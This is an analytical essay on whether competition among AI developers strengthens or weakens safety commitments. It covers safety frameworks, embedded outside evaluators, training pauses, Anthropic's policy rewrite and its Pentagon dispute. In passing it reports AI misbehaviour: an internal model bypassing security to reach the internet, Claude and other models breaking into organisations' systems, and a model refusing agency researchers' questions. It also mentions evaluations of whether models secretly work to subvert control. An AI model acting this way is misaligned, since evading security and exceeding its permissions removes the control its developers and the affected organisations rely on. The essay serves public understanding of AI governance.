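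|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 | 35% | C+, then C+ |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | 33% | C, then C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | 20% | C−, then C |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | 22% | D, then D |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 17 | 18% | D, then D |

Each framework names some dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and attaches safeguards to the thresholds, but the frameworks differ a great deal in what they cover and how much they demand. Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not models that escape human control. xAI's draft applied only to models that it had not begun to develop. Its final version, in August 2025, covered lying, but set the limit at dishonesty in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. A comparison based only on publication dates would count that framework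 as equal to Anthropic's.

Developers have also revised their frameworks, and some later weakened their promises. Anthropic rewrote its framework in October 2024. The announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, described new capability thresholds and better procedures for judging whether safeguards were adequate. It kept the commitment not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. It also called the new approach "more flexible", which a reader could take as an improvement or a loosening.

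Late in 2025, SaferAI's researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and none scored above 35%. They calculated that a company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve would score 52%. Two years after the first framework, then, companies had copied one another only in part. Even the best-scoring company could have gained 17 points by borrowing from others, so the useful ideas did not all come from one careful developer. Copying every good practice would still have left each company with about half marks, because there were few examples of some practices to copy. Almost none of the companies, for example, had stated how large a risk of disaster it would accept.

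#### Adler's objection

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, accepts that competition can make companies safer. When customers complain about an unreliable model, its developer hurries to fix it, and rivals then need a fix too. But he argues that this pressure doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic's framework, so he thinks any race to the top is slow. He calls this the "adoption problem". For the most dangerous systems, every relevant developer has to adopt safe enough practices, and competition doesn't guarantee that the last one will.

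In the earlier example of three developers with yearly disaster risks of 1%, 1% and 5%, halving the riskiest developer's risk cut the total from about 6.9% to 4.4%. If the two careful developers instead learn from each other and both halve their risk, the total falls only to 5.9%. The gradings suggest that influence has run mostly among the more careful developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published early and their grades rose during 2025, while Meta and xAI published late and stayed at D.

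A defender of the frameworks can reply that even a bad one is better than none, because outsiders can check whether the company keeps its promises and press it to make better ones. Anthropic has also faced such pressure. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the tests Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of skill at AI research in one of its models. Without a published framework, he would have had no stated standard to cite.

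This is a good argument for publishing, but it depends on criticism having consequences. A company that does not fear losing recruits or customers can ignore a D grade. The argument also applies less well to Chinese developers such as Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu, because Western critics know much less about their policies.

Government summits explain the timing of Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's frameworks much better than competition with Anthropic does. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit in May 2024. At that summit, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published on 3 February, and xAI released a draft on the day the Paris summit opened. Anthropic may have contributed indirectly, since governments could hardly have asked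 for frameworks so confidently if nobody had written one. In that case, its framework would have given governments a model for what to ask of every company, and the late adopters would still have been responding to the governments.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, developers matched each other's promises much more quickly. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators embedded in the company. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. He also wanted governments to require the same of other companies, but Anthropic would not wait for them. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would do likewise.

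Musk and Hassabis also praised the essay, but according to Business Standard they did not make the same promise. Musk recalled his own suggestion that developers review one another's models before release, and Hassabis repeated his proposal for an industry-wide standards body. So one rival matched the pledge and two supported the general idea, which fits Adler's complaint about coverage.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, reported that other evaluators had much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

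OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce would judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire would study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research would examine whether models might secretly work against their developers. Apollo's terms differ from METR's at Anthropic.

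| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Access | Most internal information, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, training data, records and unfinished models, within agreed limits |
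| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Company's power over publication | No veto, but it can demand narrow redactions | It can withhold supporting evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) gives the details of Apollo's access. Both evaluators may tell the public that the company has removed something and what they think of the removal. This makes it harder for the company to hide a finding, although readers still cannot check the removed evidence.

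In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of organisations and its decision to invite them, but concluded that the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. The agreements were short pilots, the evaluators could not read the company's internal chat, and none of the four organisations was responsible for checking whether OpenAI followed its own safety policies, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

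Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had only recently become more open. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, which limits the evaluators' independence. Still, METR has published at least one finding that was inconvenient for Anthropic. After reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate appeared only weeks before Amodei called again for slower progress.

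### Pauses and delays

A developer that promises to admit evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time. Stopping work on a new model is a larger sacrifice, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done this in 2026. OpenAI slowed the scaling of its models in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its coming model, Astra, might be extremely good at cyberattacks. Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace that summer. Adler told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

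In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* linked the pause to an incident in which an internal model had bypassed security measures to reach the internet. Later that month, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* attributed the decision to OpenAI researchers' worries about unauthorised behaviour.

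Neither step slowed OpenAI for long. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* noted that the company announced more powerful models in the following months, and by November Zvi's weekly review was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A short pause can be worthwhile if a company uses it to fix what went wrong, but outsiders who see only a late model and a successor soon afterwards can't tell whether the company gave up much.

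#### The announcements of 30 November

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, until January at the earliest. He said the delay was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to steal the model (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He also said that no incident had prompted it.

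Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, which slightly slows the use of AI to build better AI. During the wait, Anthropic may use the model for safety and security work.

Amodei said Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) listed other measures, including separate computing clusters for sensitive models and repairs to more than 18,000 internal security flaws. It also reported that Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, which would recover some of the lost time. Whether the company keeps its main promise will not be clear until January, when it must either begin training or extend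 the delay.

The delay did not visibly alarm investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The company also released research findings that day, so the rise does not show that investors reward caution. But it weakens the argument that a short delay is always too expensive for a listed company.

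A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for shared limits on AI's intelligence that could rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards, starting with evidence that people can still monitor what the model does. They announced no new delay but pointed to the September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost", and argued that without shared standards the more cautious companies would be at a disadvantage.

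OpenAI did take one concrete step, by publishing how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. If *P* is the probability a model assigns to a whole passage and *n* is the number of pieces into which it divides the passage, then

*perplexity = P^(−1/n)*

A model has a perplexity of 8 if, on average, it gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 8. OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing to an IQ score for models and wants to use it, along with other tests, to define the thresholds.

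Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Suppose two models assign the same passage the same probability, 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 100 pieces, its perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. If the other divides it into 200 pieces, its perplexity is 2², or 4. The second looks much more capable, although both predict the passage equally well. Companies would have to agree on the same text and unit before they could use perplexity as a common limit. Until then, outsiders can use OpenAI's figures mostly to follow OpenAI's own progress. Sharing them is still a real concession, because the company regards them as commercially sensitive.

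### Would the rivals have acted anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic clearly moved in a similar direction during 2026, but it is much less clear that one influenced the other, since both had suffered serious incidents. After reviewing 141,000 of its own test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Meta reported a similar case in August. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google reported similar break-ins that had taken place in May.

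The American government was also intervening before any of the autumn's pledges. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the July letter on pacing. Two Anthropic researchers resigned with public warnings shortly before Amodei's first essay, one of them complaining that AI companies invest too little in safety. Anthropic, which is supposed to raise other developers' safety standards, may itself have been responding to pressure from the government and employees.

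OpenAI's pauses are the weakest evidence for Anthropic's influence. The August slowdown came before Amodei's September essay, and the September pause followed OpenAI's own security failure. OpenAI's statement of 30 November appeared hours after Amodei's, but Altman had made the same argument weeks earlier. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported on 4 November that he wanted the requirement of human control to "ultimately constrain AI progress". At most, Amodei's essay affected the timing and perhaps the decision to release the perplexity figures.

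Altman's promise about embedded evaluators is better evidence. He made it the day Amodei published his proposal, said he agreed with Amodei, and accepted employee-like access, an unusual detail that nobody had required of him. But when OpenAI signed its agreements in November, it linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies had signed with President Trump in September, and did not mention Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interpreted this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, and reported that California had sued the company over its safety record the same week.

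OpenAI has arranged the independent assessment of safety controls that the Accord called for, but it has not yet delivered the employee-like access that Altman promised following Anthropic's example. This suggests that a rival's example was enough to produce a promise, while the government's request had more influence on what OpenAI did. This is one case, and the pilots could still grow into what Altman promised. Amodei also writes that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own, so part of the government's request may have originated with Anthropic.

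Anthropic's conduct is also hard to attribute to the events of the autumn. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reported that the company had been building its system of evaluators since 2025, and METR had reviewed several of its risk reports before receiving an office there. This supports Anthropic's claim to have acted early. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the more cynical view that the September essay was marketing before the company's share offering, although he takes Amodei at his word. The training delay fits that view less well, since Anthropic announced it eleven days after the shares began trading.

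#### What would show imitation

A rival's action is good evidence of imitation only if the action would have been unlikely without it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic influences OpenAI. Suppose also that OpenAI had a 95% chance of inviting outside assessors in 2026 if Anthropic influenced it, and an 80% chance if not. The second figure is high because OpenAI's incidents and the Accord also gave it reasons to invite them. Seeing the assessors arrive should then raise this person's belief in Anthropic's influence only from 50% to 54%.

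The 14-day waiting period would be a better test because no incident or regulator had demanded that exact measure, so a rival would have little reason to introduce it independently. Suppose the chance of OpenAI adopting a similar period within a year were 10% with Anthropic's influence and 2% without it. Seeing it happen would then raise the same person's belief in that influence from 50% to 83%. The evidence would be stronger still if OpenAI adopted the period before any law required it and described it in similar terms. These probabilities are invented, but their exact values don't change the conclusion that an unusual, specific measure is better evidence of copying than a sensible one that every developer had reason to take.

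Researchers could also look at what happens when a company drops a practice. If rivals adopted it to keep up, some of them will probably drop it too, whereas a rival that adopted it because of its own incidents will probably keep it. Internal documents would be more direct evidence, and California's lawsuit might make some of OpenAI's public.

Amodei's account of how practices spread through recruiting can be tested in the same way. Companies often ask candidates why they turned down an offer. If OpenAI's or Google's records showed that many candidates had mentioned a particular Anthropic practice, and that managers had discussed those answers before adopting it, the case for a race to the top would no longer depend on the word of Anthropic's chief executive.

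## How competition loosens a developer's own commitments

A developer that watches its rivals can follow them in loosening safety commitments as well as in strengthening them. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them had allowed themselves to judge their own models against competitors' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) collected the passages that allow this in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London.

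### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then admit how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it could "adjust accordingly" if a rival released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it set stricter conditions. It would have to confirm the facts, conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

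Google DeepMind may lower the security around a model if public models with weaker security can do much the same. Meta treats a model as critically dangerous only if a given disaster "would not occur without this particular model", so a similar model from a rival could keep Meta from treating its own that way. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available.

These clauses appeared in quick succession. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and OpenAI in April, although neither company's first framework had anything similar. As with safeguards, the dates are consistent with imitation but do not prove it, since all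 three companies had reckless rivals to worry about and could have acted independently.

#### When matching a rival adds no risk

The clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what would exist without it. The idea is often sensible. If terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's model, a developer that safeguards its own model may protect nobody and could spend the money on something more useful. But Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this reasoning to hold for misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together.

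Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon. Sixty of them know about a model without safeguards and can run it, while the other 40 use only a well-known assistant they already have. If the assistant's developer drops its safeguard, the number who can get help rises from 60 to 100, even though an equally dangerous model was already available.

The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each. One gives bad health advice that seriously injures one user in 100,000 each year, and the other injures one in a million. Together they injure 110 people a year. If the safer chatbot's developer lowers its standard to match its rival's, the total rises to 200. The risk of losing control also grows with the number of models. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the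 chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

A developer must also judge its rival correctly, which is hard to do from outside. Developers can be unsure even about their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret. And a company that would save money by relaxing its own commitments has an interest in concluding that its rival's model is very capable and poorly protected.

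#### How small increases add up

Even if developers judge the risk of each change accurately, their changes can together cause a large increase in risk. Suppose six developers use the same test, which allows any change that raises the industry's total risk by no more than 10%. If each developer relaxes its safeguards once by the full amount allowed, the total rises to 1.1⁶, or 1.77 times its original level. If each does so again with its next model, the total reaches 1.1¹², more than three times the original.

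All 12 of these decisions pass the test because each developer compares its change with a total that earlier changes have already raised. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, would prevent it, because the first developer would use up the whole 10% and the second would fail the test.

Standards could also fall suddenly. If one developer abandons a safeguard, every rival with such a clause may follow, so the least responsible company can set the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI could still lower its safeguards in response to a rival, though its promise to stay more protective than that rival limits how far.

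Other industries seldom accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport rules instead require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. The brief also describes a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure there, but some courts would hold all the owners liable. A developer that knew about a danger, introduced a safeguard and then removed it because of a rival might be in a similar legal position.

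### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had not used its clause by 24 February 2026, when it replaced the whole policy. In 2023, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind its ability to build them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), omits that promise.

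The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff can use. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding and include security strong enough to protect a powerful model's weights from most state-backed thieves. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

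Its remaining promises to delay a model depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed the competitors' protection, and delay until it can |
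| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. The table leaves out a close race among several developers in which at least one cannot show that its model is safe. That case most resembles the present, when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic does not promise to delay in it.

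Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters even though both policies depend on what rivals do. Suppose two developers each promise to keep strong safeguards unless the other drops them. If both start with strong safeguards, neither has a reason to change, and both stay safe. If each instead promises to adopt strong safeguards once the other has, and both start with weak ones, neither has a reason to change, and both stay unsafe.

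#### The company's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act, and American politics had turned against regulation. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. RAND, a research organisation, had judged the strictest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

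The policy also gives a competitive reason, which is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protection, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the first such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite, put more emphasis on flaws in the old design. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explained that Anthropic would have had to slow down by itself if it found that a model had crossed a high threshold. This gave the company a reason to avoid such a finding. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

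This flaw also comes from competition, because a finding of danger would have been much less damaging if rivals had slowed down too. Karnofsky expected some companies close behind the leaders to "see any unilateral pause or slowdown as an opportunity rather than a warning". His expectation is more pessimistic than Gan's model, in which rivals slow down a little when one developer holds back.

#### Broken promises and honest ones

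The harshest criticism was that people had relied on the promise. Zvi collected examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly rebuked someone for doubting that the policy set clear conditions for a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka argued that these assurances had made it more acceptable to work at Anthropic and had quietened its critics. Zvi also recalled earlier assurances that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of capabilities, which it later did.

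Anthropic can reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the escape clause was public. Karnofsky accepted, however, that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firm commitment. Zvi also noted that the substance had changed, because the old clause applied only if another developer reached a danger threshold first, and Anthropic may now be the first to cross one.

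Williams and Freund worried that dropping the promise would remove a useful warning. A company that stopped its own work would convince many people that the danger was serious, but one that reported an unacceptable risk and then justified going ahead would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises, without publishing comparable reports.

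They nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably because they thought the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have honoured the promise, which in its view meant falling behind and losing its influence. Or it could have kept the promise until it became inconvenient and then used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that any added risk was small. Williams and Freund preferred an open admission of what the company would not do. Even Zvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he thought showed more integrity than quietly breaking the promise later.

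This is a strong argument against leaving a promise in place when a company expects to break it, but it does not follow that the company should promise nothing. A developer that thought it had a 20% chance of pausing could say so, and recruits and regulators could take that into account. Williams and Freund suggested other promises that Anthropic could have kept without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it released very capable models.

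The rewrite probably did little to reduce Anthropic's direct influence over how fast its rivals move. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a promise to go slowly restrains rivals only if they believe it, and there is no sign that any developer slowed down because of Anthropic's promise. But the promise may have affected what other developers were willing to promise, which is why Williams and Freund cared how other companies would react to the rewrite.

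Karnofsky wrote that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Zvi expected Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 is the closest it has come to such a pause, but the delay was short and smaller research projects continued, so it does not clearly refute either of them. By then, Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times, and the July version still had an appendix on competitors.

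### The Pentagon dispute

On 26 February 2026, two days after publishing the looser policy, Anthropic refused to loosen a narrower commitment. Its terms for the American defence department prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reported that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording.

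The government then did more than buy elsewhere. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label officials normally use for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. His department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also asked some contractors to certify that they were not using them, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

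Murgia reported that OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, and that Google followed. The agreement allowed the military to run OpenAI's models on a classified network, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI claimed it had negotiated its safeguards independently.

#### The courts

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, Fortune (2026) reported. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which would have been unlikely if it feared sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

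In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. This second law covers risks from any supplier, not just an adversary, so in the majority's view it did not matter that Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

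The ruling may matter to other suppliers that restrict how customers use their products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a transport company that refuses to send employees into a war zone without protection would now also be a supply chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings before. The Pentagon can continue to exclude Anthropic unless the full court rehears the case and changes the result.

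#### Other customers and investors

Anthropic could have lost customers far beyond the military because of the designation. Lin's first ruling eased fears, mentioned in Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*, that the company would become "an industry pariah". The risk was greatest with defence contractors, which may have to stop using Claude for work under defence contracts. Whether they would also have to stop using it for ordinary office tasks would depend on the case, according to lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Some contractors may find it simpler not to use Claude at all.

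Investors did not seem to think the damage was severe. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November, eight weeks after losing in Washington. On the first day of trading, they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) linked his remarks to the falling share price, but the shares had lost much of their early gain before he spoke. The high valuation suggests that investors expected most customers to stay, but it does not show whether any customers chose Claude because of the refusal.

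#### What the buyer finally got

Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the Pentagon. It also changed what the Pentagon could do if OpenAI's and Google's safeguards rule out the same uses in practice as Anthropic's two prohibitions. In that case, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI and Google that it had rejected from Anthropic, and the public gained protection that the dispute may have helped to secure. If the safeguards allow those uses, Anthropic gave up the business and the Pentagon got what it wanted from other suppliers.

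The available evidence points towards the second answer. Hegseth had ordered that contracts allow any lawful use, so a supplier could hardly keep a prohibition that went further than the law. Michael said in November that Anthropic was a risk because its terms ruled out uses the department needed. His examples, battlefield management and weapons development, are broader than the two prohibited uses in the court's account. His argument would also have applied to the other suppliers if they had insisted on similar limits.

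Even so, the Pentagon took longer to replace Claude than to sign a contract with OpenAI. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. By November, Michael said that it no longer used Claude for "war activities". The refusal may therefore have delayed some uses, and it certainly made the public more aware of them, but neither effect is a lasting limit on the Pentagon.

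### How quickly a rival can step in

Restraint costs a developer the most, and achieves the least, when a rival can replace it quickly. Suppose a buyer's contract has 24 months left. The uses the supplier allows are worth $10 million a month to the buyer, and the uses it forbids would be worth $2 million a month. A rival would allow everything.

| Time needed to replace the supplier | Buyer loses | Buyer gains | Buyer's best choice |
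|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $10 million of permitted use | 23 months of forbidden use, worth $46 million | Replace the supplier |
| Six months | $60 million of permitted use | 18 months of forbidden use, worth $36 million | Accept the restriction |

The buyer is better off replacing the supplier if doing so takes less than four months. If every capable supplier insisted on the same restriction, the buyer would have to accept it or do without.

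Speed matters in the same way when a developer pauses training. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still lead, but one that is three months ahead would fall behind. This explains why Anthropic now promises to delay only while it has a significant lead, or when all its competitors are equally careful. It also explains how Anthropic could give up one commitment and keep another in the same week. Refusing the Pentagon risked Anthropic's business with one customer and that customer's contractors, whereas a long pause would have threatened its entire position at the frontier.

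Easy replacement is not always bad for society. In a democracy, many people would rather have elected governments than private companies decide how the military uses a lawful technology. If Anthropic had been the only developer, its two prohibitions would have bound the government whether or not voters agreed with them. Someone who cares a lot about keeping power spread out could welcome the Pentagon's ability to switch to another developer, even if they thought Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons and surveillance.

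The government treated Anthropic differently when it had no obvious substitute for the company's model. In May 2026, while the designation was in force, Michael called that model, Mythos, "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because of the model's particular ability to find and fix security holes.

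## What several independent developers add that one could not

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies had models to sell it. Having several developers can bring benefits like this even if none of them is unusually careful. Several companies can make more attempts at a hard problem, test each other's systems, compete on price and stop any one of them from holding all the power. The size of these benefits depends on how much the companies differ.

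### More attempts at the same problem

Suppose three developers are each looking for a reliable way to detect deception by an AI model, and each has a 30% chance of finding one. If their chances are independent, all three fail with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. With *n* developers that each succeed with probability *p*, the formula is

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

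The gain shrinks if the developers all try the same approach. Suppose all three try to spot deception in a model's internal numbers, and there is a 50% chance that this approach can work at all. If it can, each developer has a 60% chance of making it work. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47%.

| Number of developers | Independent approaches | Same approach |
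|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

If the shared approach can't work, adding developers doesn't help, so the right-hand column never rises above 50%. A single company that divided its researchers among three different approaches could do better than three rivals that copied each other. But rivals have separate managers who decide which ideas to fund, so one manager's bad judgement doesn't end all work on an idea. Rivals also waste effort when one company keeps a failed experiment secret and others repeat it.

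One developer's success in making a powerful AI system safe is enough only if the other developers adopt its methods. Optimists expect them to, because once one company has done this at a reasonable cost, its rivals have no excuse for not doing the same. Pessimists doubt that a company would share such valuable knowledge with its competitors.

In the example, all three developers succeed independently only 2.7% of the time, exactly two succeed 18.9% of the time, and exactly one succeeds 44.1% of the time. If each developer that failed has an 80% chance of adopting a successful rival's method, the chance that all three end up with a successful method is 2.7% + 0.8 × 18.9% + 0.64 × 44.1%, or 46%. If the chance of adoption is below about 60%, the result is lower than the 30% chance a lone developer would have had. For dangers that any one developer can cause, three developers that don't share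 their methods are therefore worse than one.

Evidence of danger spreads more easily than a method does. If one company showed convincingly that ordinary training produces models that deceive their developers, every government and rival could act on the finding without adopting the company's methods.

### Developers testing each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran the tests it normally used for its own models on the other's released models. They published the results on 27 August. Each company accessed the other's models through an API, the connection outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each also switched off some safety filters that would have interfered with the other's tests.

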